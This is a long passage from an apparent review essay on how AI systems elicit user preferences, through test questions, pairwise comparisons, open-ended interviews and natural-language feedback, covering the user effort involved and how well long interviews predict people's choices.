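The improvement from 40% to 84% and the reductions in cognitive load and mental demand were statistically significant. The improvement to 64% and the differences in time were not.

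Discarding programs can't account for most of the improvement. A participant who judged both tests correctly still had three or four programs to choose from, so a random pick would have been right 25% to 33% of the time instead of 20%. The tests probably also helped people understand the task and check the remaining code. Because the researchers supplied the tasks, the study shows that test questions help people recognise a correct program, but not that they help people work out what they want.

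When a user answers wrongly, the system discards the correct program. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to type the output themselves typed 3. A proposed answer can therefore prevent a mistake, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it.

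In another test of TiCoder, the simulated user never made a mistake. On 427 short Python problems, one question raised the share of problems for which GPT-4's top-ranked program was correct from 67.1% to 81.6%. Four more questions raised it only to 83.7%. Current models make far fewer errors on such short functions, so a system like TiCoder would have fewer incorrect programs to discard. But they still can't determine, without asking, whether a particular user wants [3, 1] or [1, 3].

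Later systems keep the idea of comparing programs but change the question or who answers it. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025) looks for inputs on which programs produce different outputs, then has a language model choose the right output. This saves the user's time, but makes sense only if the user's request determines which output is right.

*Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that generates several configurations for a set of cloud servers, then asks the user a plain yes-or-no question about one difference between them, such as whether to include a NAT gateway (a component that lets private servers reach the internet). The user doesn't have to read the configurations, which would be long. The system discards those that don't fit the answer and generates new ones if none are left.

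### Drafts, designs and images

Most things that people ask a model to make don't have a single correct output to test. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people interactive pages that Claude had generated, for example to plan an event on a budget, and asked what they would keep or change. The participants requested 332 changes. One wanted to click on a slice of the budget's pie chart to see a further breakdown, another wanted a plain list instead, and a third had no use for the proportions. An interviewer probably wouldn't have thought to ask about this before the chart existed.

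The number of requests doesn't show how much the changes mattered, because the researchers had prompted people to look for them. Without that prompting, a polished draft can discourage criticism. One participant said that changing the page wasn't his first thought because shadows and rounded corners made it look finished, and that he would have been more inclined to change plain boxes. Another couldn't think of anything better once he had seen the model's version. Others knew what they wanted but worried that the model would redesign the whole page if they asked for one small change.

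Kim and colleagues propose asking a few questions first, then showing a rough sketch with alternative layouts, and finally marking what the user can still change on the finished page. In a trial with 12 people, responses to these prompts varied more from person to person than from task to task, so a single style of asking is unlikely to suit everyone.

Showing alternatives side by side also shows users that they have a choice. *DimSteer* (2026) applies this to writing, with controls for qualities such as how direct or deferential a message sounds. The reasoning is that writers may not realise they want a warmer message until they see that warmth can vary.

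The image study by Wen and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Each question shows several images meant to differ in only one feature, such as lighting. One participant had never thought about lighting but said that "seeing the options, I definitely had a preference". Another began with a 21-word description of a bedroom and ended with a 160-word prompt that specified pop art and lights under the furniture. People who answered the questions generated an average of 4.9 images before they were satisfied, compared with 8.1 for those who wrote their own prompts.

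It isn't clear whether these people discovered preferences they already had or formed them on the spot. *DimSteer* cites the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued that people often construct their preferences from the options they are shown. If that happened here, a different set of images would have led to a different bedroom, and the participant might have been just as happy with it. This matters little for a picture, but more for software that a salon owner will have to use every day.

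People can judge only what the system shows them. Wen and colleagues let participants answer "Other" and describe something else, but participants did so for fewer than 5% of the questions, and 46 of the 64 never did. The options may have been good, or typing an alternative may have been too much trouble. A few participants complained that the images didn't include what they wanted.

Test questions have the same limit, because the system asks only about cases where its programs disagree. If all four programs had kept the first copy, the system would never have asked about order, and a user who wanted a sorted list would have received the wrong program without warning. With GPT-4, at least one of 100 programs was correct for 87.4% of the Python problems, so even perfect answers couldn't have raised the success rate above that. Better models will more often include a correct program, but their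 programs may also share the same default assumptions, and then the system wouldn't ask whether the user wants something unusual. An open-ended question such as "Does the order matter?" can help even when the programs agree, but someone has to think of asking it.

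## How much effort does it ask of the user?

People who write a prompt have to do all the work of deciding what to mention. The tennis reader, for instance, has to remember what matters to them, including interests they weren't thinking about at first, and put it into words. They may also have to judge particular cases, such as a report on a tennis champion's tax trial. And they have to check that they have covered everything, which is difficult because people rarely notice what they have forgotten.

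Each method leaves a different share of this work to the user:

| Method | Remembering | Putting into words | Judging cases | Checking completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-written prompt | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Labelled examples | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes-or-no questions | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Open-ended questions | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Pairwise comparisons | No | No | Yes | No |

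With prompts and labelled examples, the user usually has to make sure the specification is comprehensive, as Li and colleagues point out. The people who wrote prompts in their study were overconfident that they had done so. In an interview, the model chooses what to cover, and a user who notices a gap can mention it in their next answer. An open-ended question about hobbies supplies the subject, but the user still has to remember that they enjoy articles about tennis. In pairwise comparisons, the user only clicks on one of two options and can't fill a gap, so they have no reason to check for one.

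Interviews also require users to read and interpret each question, which they don't have to do when writing a prompt. Handa and colleagues limited each option in their pairwise comparisons to two features because, in preliminary tests, this best balanced the information gained from a question against the effort of answering it.

### Ratings of mental demand

Li and colleagues measured effort with a single question, which participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7 before they saw the test cases. Prompt writers rated how mentally demanding it was to write their answer, and everyone else rated how demanding it was to interact with the chatbot. The wording comes from the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard questionnaire that covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

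Participants found interviews no more demanding than writing a prompt. They found labelling examples and answering yes-or-no questions the least demanding, which makes sense because neither requires people to find their own words. The paper's abstract also says that interviews took less effort than labelling examples, but the results section makes this claim only about writing prompts.

These ratings measure only how hard the work felt. People writing prompts could stop after two minutes if they had nothing to add, but the chatbot kept asking questions for the full five minutes. So someone who found the interview slightly easier may still have done more work in total.

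The interviews spared participants some of the effort of recalling relevant points by raising ones they hadn't considered, more so for the ethics of stealing bread and for email addresses than for articles. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the trickier, less intuitive edge cases in those two domains. But new points also create work, because a person who has never thought about plus signs in email addresses now has to form an opinion on them. The most useful questions may therefore not be the ones that feel easiest.

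Handa and colleagues asked about mental demand in the same way and found similar levels for all their methods, including open-ended questions. Even the confusing version, in which participants had to decode bare lists of features, got a similar rating, so the rating is probably not very sensitive. Each participant used only one method and had nothing to compare it with.

Participants were also poor at judging how completely the questions had covered their preferences. Those who answered pairwise comparisons that GPT-4 wrote without the statistical model rated the coverage highly at first, but their ratings dropped significantly after they saw the test articles. Leaving the model to check for completeness can make users feel that it has been thorough when it hasn't.

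Wen and colleagues measured workload with the full NASA-TLX in their image study. People who chose between sample images reported no greater workload than people who wrote their own prompts, and were happier with the results. Their greater satisfaction makes this somewhat stronger evidence than a low workload rating alone.

### Comparisons for people who tire easily

When there are many cases, judging them can become the hardest part of the work. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) studied this with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis and limited use of their arms. The aim was to learn how fast each person wanted an assistive robot to move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how much distance it should keep.

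The participants watched videos of the robot fetching things in a kitchen to prepare a meal. Each of them then tried three methods, in an order that varied from person to person:

- In a questionnaire, they picked a level for the robot's settings in seven situations.
- In pairwise comparisons, they chose between two versions of the robot's behaviour, with the aim of covering every possible pair.
- In natural-language feedback, they watched the task in stages and said or typed whatever they thought of it.

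The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, since *m* options make *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs. In Shankar and colleagues' study, complete coverage required 153 comparisons, the number of pairs that 18 options would make. Participants completed about 41 in 30 minutes, when the researchers ended each session to prevent extreme fatigue. At that pace, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

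Natural-language feedback took an average of 6 minutes 16 seconds, and participants used from 4 to 226 words. It scored better than pairwise comparisons on every NASA-TLX workload scale. A language model then turned the feedback into rules for the robot, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching from the side. Participants generally agreed that the rules suited them, and three occupational therapists judged that the rules matched what participants had said.

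Natural-language feedback had less of an advantage over the questionnaire, which took only 4 minutes 10 seconds. It still scored better for mental demand, physical demand and performance, but slightly worse for effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the worse scores to one participant who gave the feedback immediately after the exhausting comparisons. Without that participant, natural-language feedback scored better on these two scales too, but removing one of ten participants can easily change the order.

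The study shows that exhaustive pairwise comparison is a heavy burden for this group, but it doesn't show that selective comparison is. Handa and colleagues' system asked users only the most informative of 990 possible comparisons, for five minutes. Shankar and colleagues argue that even selective methods are too demanding for people with severe impairments, but they didn't test one. They also didn't compare how accurately the three methods captured what people wanted, partly because nobody finished the comparisons. The natural-language method had no follow-up questions, so it was closer to commenting on a draft than to an interview.

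*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), another robot study, found pairwise comparisons less physically demanding than demonstrations, in which people taught a robot by moving it by hand. The average rating was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations, with 12 people in each group. The researchers found no evidence that comparisons increased mental workload, though with groups this small they could easily have missed a moderate increase.

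Telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about made comparisons easier for some of them, who liked having something to focus on. Others felt constrained and preferred to balance the features themselves, and one wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature relative to the rest.

### Speaking and typing

Users take less time to answer when they can speak. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had language models interview people in Germany about migration policy. They randomly assigned 1,039 people to speak, type or choose between the two, then gave them a standard survey on the same subject. The main analysis covers the 571 people whose complete interviews the researchers could match to their survey answers.

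| | Spoken | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per respondent | 608.8 | 299.8 |
| Median words per respondent | 555.5 | 222.0 |
| Average words per minute | 52.5 | 21.1 |
| Median length in minutes | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Had no difficulty giving answers | 55.6% | 79.4% |

People who spoke their answers produced about twice as many words as people who typed, in roughly the same time. Typed answers also shortened much more than spoken ones after about the tenth turn, which Wuttke and colleagues interpret as fatigue. An interviewer that asks its most important questions last may get only brief replies to them.

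Respondents rated the interview as more motivating and engaging than the standard survey, and most said it captured their views better. Yet many preferred a standard survey for next time, particularly those who had typed their answers. They apparently thought the interview was good but not worth the effort of repeating. A rating of mental demand alone would not have shown this.

Speaking has its own drawbacks. Most people who could choose preferred to type, and dropout was concentrated among those who had to speak. Some people had trouble with the technology, and others complained that the interviewer replied too quickly or too slowly. Those who chose to speak strongly preferred the interview to the survey, but they were presumably the people most comfortable talking to a computer. Letting users choose seems better than making everyone speak.

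The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speech, because the two versions used different models and interfaces, and only the spoken one let people interrupt. Some of the extra words may not have been useful, since removing four fifths of each interview in Park and colleagues' study made predictions only slightly less accurate.

### Thirty-six questions before the first answer

An interview can also move work from the end of a task to the beginning. Someone who sends a chatbot a short prompt often has to correct the result several times, whereas an interviewer asks for the missing details first. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PAWNI, a system that asks mostly multiple-choice questions and turns the answers into a detailed prompt. The study measured effort with NASA-TLX and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical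 activity through sensors on the scalp.

Only four people compared PAWNI with an ordinary chatbot. Each did a different complex task, such as specifying a mobile app or planning a 30-day trip, first with the chatbot and on a later day with PAWNI. With the chatbot, they sent an average of 6.25 messages, of which 2.75 corrected or redirected the model. With PAWNI, they answered an average of 36 questions, and then one prompt was enough.

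PAWNI took slightly longer than the chatbot on average (46.5 minutes versus 44.0). Its time included 37.5 minutes for the questions and the system's processing. But all four participants reported a lower workload with PAWNI, with an average score of 21.7 out of 100, compared with 39.6 for the chatbot. They may have found explaining what they wanted less tiring than fixing the chatbot's output.

The EEG results were less clear. Sankar and colleagues measured mental load as the ratio of theta waves at the front of the head to alpha waves further back, with a higher ratio indicating greater load. The ratio fell by 35% and 27% for two participants and by only 1% for a third. It rose by 38%, from 1.55 to 2.14, for the fourth, who was designing a course on quantum computing, although that person's self-rated workload fell from 51.7 to 27.5.

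Sankar and colleagues suggest that the questions made this participant think harder about an unfamiliar subject, but that the effort felt productive. That is plausible, since the participant said the questions raised aspects of course design they would otherwise have missed. If they are right, NASA-TLX partly measures whether people feel their effort was worthwhile. But one person's EEG could have changed for many other reasons.

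Another problem is that everyone used PAWNI second, after they had already worked on the same task. Practice more likely made the second session easier, although Sankar and colleagues argue that the order makes their results conservative. The participants also came from a single institution and could probably guess which system the researchers hoped would do better. The study is useful mainly because it shows that the two measures can conflict.

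### Which questions are tiring?

The interviewer controls much of the user's workload through the number of questions it asks, although that number is only a rough measure of effort. Wuttke and colleagues pre-tested their prompts with GPT-5 but went back to GPT-4o because GPT-5 asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, propose a more detailed one for AI agents that handle customer requests. The cost of a conversation is the sum, over all its optional questions, of

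1 + reading effort + avoidability

A language model scores reading effort and avoidability, each from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if the user has already answered it, the agent could look up the answer, the task doesn't require it, or the user can't know it.

As an example with invented scores, suppose a customer has only one order. Asking them to confirm which order they mean scores 0.1 for reading effort and 0.9 for avoidability, for a total of 2.0. Asking whether they would accept a particular replacement scores 0.3 and 0.1, for a total of 1.4. The second question is harder to read but has a lower total because only the customer can answer it.

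To test the measure, two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations and judged which conversation in each pair was more tiring. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, the annotators picked the conversation with the higher score on the measure 75.0% of the time. Avoidability alone matched their choices almost as often, at 73.6%, while the number of words in the questions was little better than chance, at 56.7%. In the other 60 pairs, they judged the conversation with more questions to be more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time.

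Pointless questions seem more tiring than long ones. However, the annotators were only reading conversations with simulated users, so they could easily skim a long question. People who have to answer it may mind the length more.

Zhang and colleagues also limited how many questions eight models could ask in four customer-service settings. The next table compares each limit with no limit. The benefit of asking is how much the task score improves compared with asking no questions.

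| Limit | Reduction in cost to the user | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 80% |

Simply telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%.

These results quantify the trade-off in Li and colleagues' objective between the user's effort and the accuracy of the result. Questions beyond the limit of three raised the task score by only 1.8 points out of 100 for each unit of effort. The limit is therefore better for users who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of effort, while more patient users are better off without it. The study did not measure how patient real users are.

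Models also differ sharply in how many questions they ask and how much the answers help. In telephone and internet support, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and improved its score by 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and improved its score by 31.9. A model can be good at the task and still ask questions inefficiently. Grok-4.3 had the second-highest score of the eight models when it asked nothing, but ranked sixth in how much its questions improved its score per unit of cost. The ratings people gave GPT-4's interviews may therefore not carry over to other models.

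### What a low rating can hide

Self-rated demand is only loosely related to how people perform. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) used NASA-TLX to check that a complex conversation with a chatbot was more demanding than a simple one. People who reported more mental demand tended to have better recall, which the paper treats as support for the ratings. But the correlation was 0.13, so the ratings account for less than 2% of the variation in recall. They may detect a large difference between two groups, but they are weak evidence of how hard a particular person worked.

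Most of the ratings also come from short, paid sessions. Li and colleagues' participants spent five minutes on the interview and earned about $12 an hour. They had agreed to answer questions, whereas someone who only wants an article to read may give up after the second question. These sessions don't show how people would feel about a new interview every time they gave an assistant a task.

Ratings can also leave out the people who found the work hardest. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI interviewer conducted a 30-minute, 123-question telephone survey. The 86% who reported a neutral or positive experience are a share of those who completed the survey, not of everyone who started it. The researchers suspect that the survey's length affected the response rate and how comfortable people felt.

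An interview may also feel easy because it elicits little. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tests, the simulated customers had an average of 7.1 unstated requirements, such as a size or a price limit. Even with no limit on questions, the agents elicited only 31.1% of them. A real customer might rate such a conversation as effortless and then receive the wrong product.

The effort two methods require is easier to compare when their results are equally good. In Sanner and colleagues' film study, describing one's taste worked as well as naming five films and took less than half the time, so it clearly took less effort. In the assistive robot study, participants found talking about the robot much less tiring than comparing its behaviours, but it is unknown which method would have produced a robot they liked better.

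## Do longer and more adaptive interviews predict a person's choices better?

Answering questions for an hour or two is far more work than writing a prompt, so a long interview is only worthwhile if it improves predictions a good deal. The best evidence that it can is a study by Park and colleagues, in which two-hour AI interviews raised a model's accuracy on the General Social Survey to 69.4%, ten percentage points higher than it would get by always choosing the most common answer. But when Su and colleagues used hour-long interviews to predict how people would resolve dilemmas, the interviews made no measurable difference.

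### What a two-hour interview provides

Park and colleagues took their script from the American Voices Project, which interviews Americans at length about their lives. The script has 99 questions, starting with a request for the participant's life story. After each answer, the AI interviewer either asked a follow-up or moved on, within a time limit for each question. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, for example, it could ask about their favourite trails. In an average interview, it asked 82 follow-ups and the participant spoke about 6,500 words.

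The model learned about individuals from their interviews and other survey answers. When it had only a participant's demographic details, its answers matched the participant's own 61% of the time and matched the ones it gave with no information about anyone 75% of the time. With the interview and other survey answers, its answers matched the participant's 73% of the time and the no-information ones 64% of the time.

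Some of this was simple retrieval, since the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, even though the researchers had removed survey questions that duplicated the script. For about four in ten, the model could infer the answer from the interview. For instance, a participant who mentioned studying full-time probably had no supervisor at work. Bullet-point summaries of the interviews worked almost as well as the transcripts (68.7%), so the model relied mostly on facts about people rather than how they talked.

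A random fifth of each transcript was enough for most of the improvement, but that fifth still included many subjects. A 24-minute interview about only a few of them might do worse. The study also didn't test interviews without follow-up questions, so it can't show whether adapting the questions helped.

The interviews did not improve predictions in the economic games, which were the closest thing in the study to real decisions. The model overestimated how often people would choose whatever earned them the most money, and more information about them didn't correct this.

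### An hour of questions, then 25 dilemmas

Su and colleagues had a DeepSeek model interview 46 adults, most in their twenties, who typed their answers. The model asked each person ten open-ended questions on fixed themes, such as fears, stress and conflicts between values. It then asked three to five adaptive follow-ups about anything unclear, inconsistent or emotionally charged, quoting the person's own words where it could. Finally, it wrote a summary of the person.

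They then answered 25 questions about everyday situations, such as how to respond to a friend who repeatedly cancels. None of the questions had a correct answer. Seventeen questions offered three or four courses of action, seven asked for a rating on a five-point scale, and one asked for a ranking. GPT-5 predicted their answers from different parts of the interview.

The researchers compared these predictions with two baselines. In one, GPT-5 answered as an ordinary person would, without any information about the participant. The other was the majority answer, the most common one among the other participants. If 70 out of 100 people would return a lost wallet, predicting "return it" for everyone is right 70% of the time. An interview improves on that only if it helps identify some of the 30 who would keep the wallet.

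| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority answer | 0.407 |
| Full interview | 0.400 |
| Ten main questions only | 0.395 |
| No information about the person | 0.392 |
| Interviewer's summary | 0.388 |

GPT-5's predictions were 0.8 percentage points more accurate with the full interview than with no information. The 95% interval ran from −2.4 to 4.1 points, so the interview may have improved accuracy by up to about four points or slightly reduced it. Longer transcripts didn't make predictions more accurate either. When DeepSeek-V4 Pro made the predictions instead, it scored 0.357 with the full interview and 0.372 with no information, where random guessing would score about 0.25.

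To test whether adapting the questions mattered, Su and colleagues had 26 of the participants also answer four fixed follow-ups, the same for everyone. One asked them to name a rule they usually followed and describe a time they broke it. Prediction accuracy for these 26 people was 0.402 with the adaptive follow-ups and 0.394 with the fixed ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The adaptive follow-ups gave better predictions for 12 people and the fixed ones for 14.

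In this comparison, participants answered the fixed questions after the dilemmas, which may have reminded them of relevant experiences and made those answers more useful. That could have hidden an advantage for adaptive questions. On the other hand, the fixed questions and their answers were somewhat shorter, which would have put the fixed questions at a disadvantage.

### What was missing from the transcripts

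The predictions could have failed because the transcripts lacked the necessary information or because GPT-5 used it badly. Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 audit all 453 wrong predictions that GPT-5 had made from the full interviews on the 17 multiple-choice questions. The auditor saw the transcript, the person's answer and GPT-5's reasoning, and placed each error in one of four categories:

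| Reason for the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the transcript separated the person's choice from the alternatives | 85.0% |
| GPT-5 drew the wrong conclusion from a relevant passage | 6.8% |
| GPT-5 failed to combine several relevant passages | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 overlooked the relevant passage | 3.8% |

In 60% of the errors in the top row, the transcript did contain something related, but it didn't settle the choice. For example, someone might say in the interview that they value loyalty, but a loyal person whose friend repeatedly cancels might either talk to the friend about it or put up with it.

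The 85% figure partly reflects the auditor's instructions. The auditor had to treat a passage as no evidence if it supported GPT-5's wrong answer at least as strongly as the right one, and it did the same when a participant's choice contradicted their stated values. Knowing the outcome may also have influenced the auditor. It found useful evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions and 15% of the wrong ones, a larger gap than one would expect from the second audit.

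In that audit, Claude saw the transcripts and questions but not the participants' answers or GPT-5's predictions. It found relevant evidence for 52% of the 782 participant-question pairs. Most of that evidence was weak, and the person had said something explicit about that kind of situation in only nine cases. Where Claude found evidence, the option it favoured was the person's actual choice 35% of the time, while the majority answer was right 48% of the time. GPT-5 was barely more accurate where Claude found evidence (0.431) than where it found none (0.410).

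Nobody checked the auditors' judgments by hand, but a second auditor, from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, largely agreed with the first, attributing 90.5% of the errors to missing evidence.

### Personality types, but not decisions

The adaptive follow-ups did help GPT-5 guess participants' personality types. Participants reported their type on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into 16 types, and could name two if they were unsure. GPT-5 then made two guesses for each person. At least one guess was right for 32.6% of participants when GPT-5 had only the ten main questions and answers, and for 54.3% when it also had the adaptive follow-ups. The fixed follow-ups seemed to help less. Among the 26 people who answered both kinds, at least one guess was right for 46.2% with the fixed follow-ups and 65.4% with the adaptive ones.

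Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit traits but not "decision policies", the rules a person applies to particular trade-offs. Their evidence about decisions is stronger than their evidence about traits. On the MBTI, the follow-ups helped for 14 people and hurt for four, and the 95% interval for the improvement runs from 4 to 39 percentage points. On the Big Five, a more widely used measure of personality, the same follow-ups raised the share of correct high-or-low predictions only from 60.4% to 61.7%.

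Park and colleagues provide better evidence that a long interview reveals traits. The correlation between predicted and actual Big Five scores was 0.83 when the predictions were based on their interviews and 0.73 when they were based on demographic details. They did not test whether the follow-up questions contributed to the higher correlation.

### Nearly twice as much speech, equally accurate predictions

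*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (the preregistered consumer study) compared adaptive and fixed questions on a larger scale. It randomly assigned homeowners to one of two interviews about replacing windows and doors. In one, GPT-5.1 asked adaptive follow-ups, and in the other, participants saw fixed open-ended questions on the same topics. Both groups spoke their answers. Professional moderators interviewed a third, smaller group, recruited separately.

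| | Adaptive AI | Fixed questions | Human moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 139 | 154 | 24 |
| Average speaking time (minutes) | 8.1 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| Average words spoken | 952 | 609 | 1,404 |
| Different customer needs found | 238 | 188 | 109 |

Adaptive questions were clearly better than fixed ones for discovering customers' needs, such as wanting lower energy bills. The number of needs found depends on the number of interviews, and each method had a similar budget of about $5,000, which paid for far fewer interviews with human moderators. In samples of 24 interviews, the adaptive AI found about as many needs as the human moderators (112 and 109), while interviews with fixed questions revealed 76. People sounded more emotionally engaged with a human moderator.

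Adaptive interviews were no better than fixed ones for predicting how a particular customer would react. A Gemini model predicted each participant's ratings of two commercials and two mailed advertisements, and their rankings of marketing claims. Its rating accuracy was 0.743 after adaptive interviews and 0.742 after fixed ones, or about one point off on a five-point scale in both cases. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal, was 0.345 after adaptive interviews and 0.344 after fixed ones.

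Even the interviews' advantage over demographic details was small. For the people who had adaptive interviews, rating accuracy rose from 0.731 to 0.743 and the ranking correlation from 0.314 to 0.345, but neither increase was statistically significant. Both increases were significant for the people who had fixed interviews. But the model received answers to questionnaires on traits such as price consciousness along with the transcripts, so the interviews may not account for all of the improvement.

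The model also explained its predictions more analytically than the participants explained their own reactions to the mailed advertisements. On a scale from 0 (intuitive) to 4 (analytical), the participants' explanations averaged 1.31 and the model's averaged 2.18. A longer account of how someone carefully chose their windows won't necessarily help a model predict whether they will like a picture.

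### Beating human predictors at photographs

Abe and colleagues report a more favourable result. Their system predicted 30 people's ratings of photographs more accurately than other people did. Its Interviewer agent asked the 30 people about topics ranging from the kinds of art they liked to whether an image had ever given them goosebumps, and its Analyzer agent took notes on the answers.

The participants served as the human predictors, and each predicted how five others would rate 45 photographs. They had unlimited time and could study 255 of each person's ratings, along with the Analyzer's notes and the Interviewer's summaries. For each person, the researchers compared several methods with the most accurate of the five human predictors.

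| Method | People for whom it beat the best human predictor (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| Full system with interview | 22 |
| Image-recognition network without interview | 22 |
| GPT-4o with 12 of the person's ratings | 17 |
| The person's own ratings at least two weeks later | 14 |
| Average rating by the other 29 participants | 8 |

The interview can't explain why the network beat the human predictors, because a network trained on the same 255 ratings without the interview beat them just as often. The interview reduced the average error by only 0.003 points.

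On average, people's predictions had the largest error of any method in the study, larger even than the error from using the other participants' average rating as the prediction. Their predictions were biased towards their own taste, so someone who loved a photograph tended to overestimate how much the other person would like it.

The full system's error was on average 21% lower than the network's for the 59 ratings of 5 out of 5, but only 2.3% lower across all the photographs. A system can do better on the highest ratings simply by predicting higher ratings in general, which would make it worse on photographs that people disliked.

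Abe and colleagues also emphasise that the system's predictions were closer to people's original ratings than their own later ratings were. A system can achieve this without knowing people's taste better than they do, because their own ratings vary from day to day. Suppose someone is equally likely to rate a photograph 3, 4 or 5 on any given day. Always predicting 4 will be off by 0.67 on average, while the person's second rating will differ from their first by an average of 0.89.

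### Does the baseline explain the difference?

The measured benefit of an interview depends on what the researchers compare it with. Li and colleagues, for example, reported improvements over the predictions GPT-4 made with no information about the person. Those predictions are easy to beat if GPT-4 is bad at guessing what most people think.

In the dilemma study, Su and colleagues recruited 20 participants in 2025 and 26 in 2026, and a different baseline did better in each group.

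| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Full interview | 0.399 | 0.402 |
| No information | 0.427 | 0.365 |
| Majority answer | 0.358 | 0.426 |

A researcher who studied either group alone and used only the weaker baseline could have reported an improvement of about four percentage points. Against the stronger baseline, the same interviews would have seemed useless. Part of this difference is probably due to chance, because the groups were small.

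Park and colleagues' result does not depend on the baseline in this way. Predictions from demographic details were 60.4% accurate, barely better than always guessing the most common answer, and predictions from interviews beat both by nine or ten points. The result sounds more impressive when compared with people's own consistency. The interview predictions were 87% as accurate as participants were at repeating their own answers two weeks later, but always guessing the most common answer was already 75% as accurate.

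### Do people differ, and do they stay the same?

An interview can help only where people disagree. Guessing the most common answer was right 59% of the time for the social survey and 41% for the dilemmas. The dilemmas left more room for an interview to help, so a lack of disagreement can't explain why it didn't improve predictions there.

The disagreement also has to be stable, because no interview can reliably predict the choices of someone who would choose differently next week. Su and colleagues did not repeat the dilemmas later, but they included five pairs of questions, with each pair presenting the same trade-off in two ways. Participants took the same side in only 32.6% of these pairs, while random answers would have matched in about 29%.

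The paired questions were not identical, so people may sometimes have had a good reason to switch sides. Still, the low figure suggests that many participants had no settled rule for an interview to discover. It also leaves unclear how accurate a perfect interviewer could have been on these dilemmas. For Park and colleagues' interviews, the repeated social survey gives a rough upper limit on accuracy.

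A weaker predictor probably isn't the main reason for the difference between the two studies either. Park and colleagues made their predictions with Claude Opus 5.5. The same model read Su and colleagues' transcripts in the blind audit, and when it found evidence, it picked the right option only 35% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the auditor had instructions to ignore what most people would do.

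### How close are the questions to the decision?

The most convincing explanation is that some interviews were more relevant than others to what the researchers wanted to predict. Park and colleagues' participants talked about work, family, religion and politics, and the survey then asked about many of the same subjects. In the dilemma study, people described their fears and values, then chose between specific courses of action. Li and colleagues' five-minute interviews about stealing bread improved predictions on that question, though no more than prompts did.

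The market-research study tested this explanation more directly. The researchers gave the model a participant's ratings of one commercial, with the participant's explanation, and had it predict their ratings of the other. They did the same with the two mailed advertisements. Adding this one reaction to a similar advertisement raised rating accuracy from 0.743 to 0.787, so the average error fell from 1.03 points to 0.85. The interview and questionnaires, about half an hour of questions about windows, had reduced the error only from 1.08 to 1.03.

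Part of this improvement may have come from learning whether someone tends to give high or low ratings. The rankings of marketing claims, which don't depend on that tendency, improved only from 0.348 to 0.370, a difference that could be due to chance. Reactions to advertisements were hard to predict under any conditions. Even when the model could read the participant's own explanation of their reaction to an advertisement, its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.74 points.

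The same reasoning applies to the wording of a question. Suppose a model has to predict whether someone will tell a colleague that their presentation was poor. If it asked, "How important is honesty to you?", most people would say "very important", so the answer would hardly distinguish one person from another. It also wouldn't show what a person does when honesty conflicts with kindness.

The model could instead ask, "When did you last have to choose between telling a colleague the truth and sparing their feelings, and what did you do?" One person might have spoken up immediately, another waited until they were alone with the colleague, and a third said nothing. These differences help the model choose between its options. The answers also describe what the person did, which may differ from what they like to think they would do.

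Asking about past behaviour isn't enough by itself, though. Su and colleagues' fixed follow-up questions about broken rules, forced compromises and conflicts with other people's needs didn't improve the predictions. A story about breaking a diet, for example, is little help in predicting whether someone would report a colleague. Su and colleagues therefore suggest short questions that have the same structure as the decision to be predicted and ask what the person did in similar situations. They haven't yet tested whether such questions would predict choices better than the majority answer does.

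## What goes wrong in the questioning, and can training fix it?

A transcript can lack the evidence a predictor needs because the interviewer chose its questions badly. Li and colleagues published an extreme case in which Mixtral interviewed someone about the articles they liked to read. The participant loved post-apocalyptic fiction but couldn't recall reading any articles about it. Mixtral asked whether they had read non-fiction about the collapse of society, then whether they had seen discussions of how such fiction influences disaster planning, then whether they had looked into what it could teach about shelters and food storage. The participant answered no each time.

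More than ten turns later, Mixtral was still on the subject and was now asking about healthcare and education in fictional societies. The participant asked to talk about running instead. Mixtral said it was great to hear that they loved running, then asked whether they had read about how running builds resilience, "either in a post-apocalyptic scenario or in real-world emergency preparedness".

Mixtral had the same prompt as GPT-4, including the instruction to favour breadth, so asking for breadth isn't always enough. Another instruction was to address different aspects each time, which Mixtral arguably did, since shelters and healthcare are different aspects of the same subject. Li and colleagues noticed that Mixtral tended to fixate on an interest as soon as a user mentioned one. Yet predictions based on its interviews were about as good as those based on GPT-4's. Perhaps most of its interviews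 went better than this one, or 16 test articles were too few to show the effect of narrow questioning.

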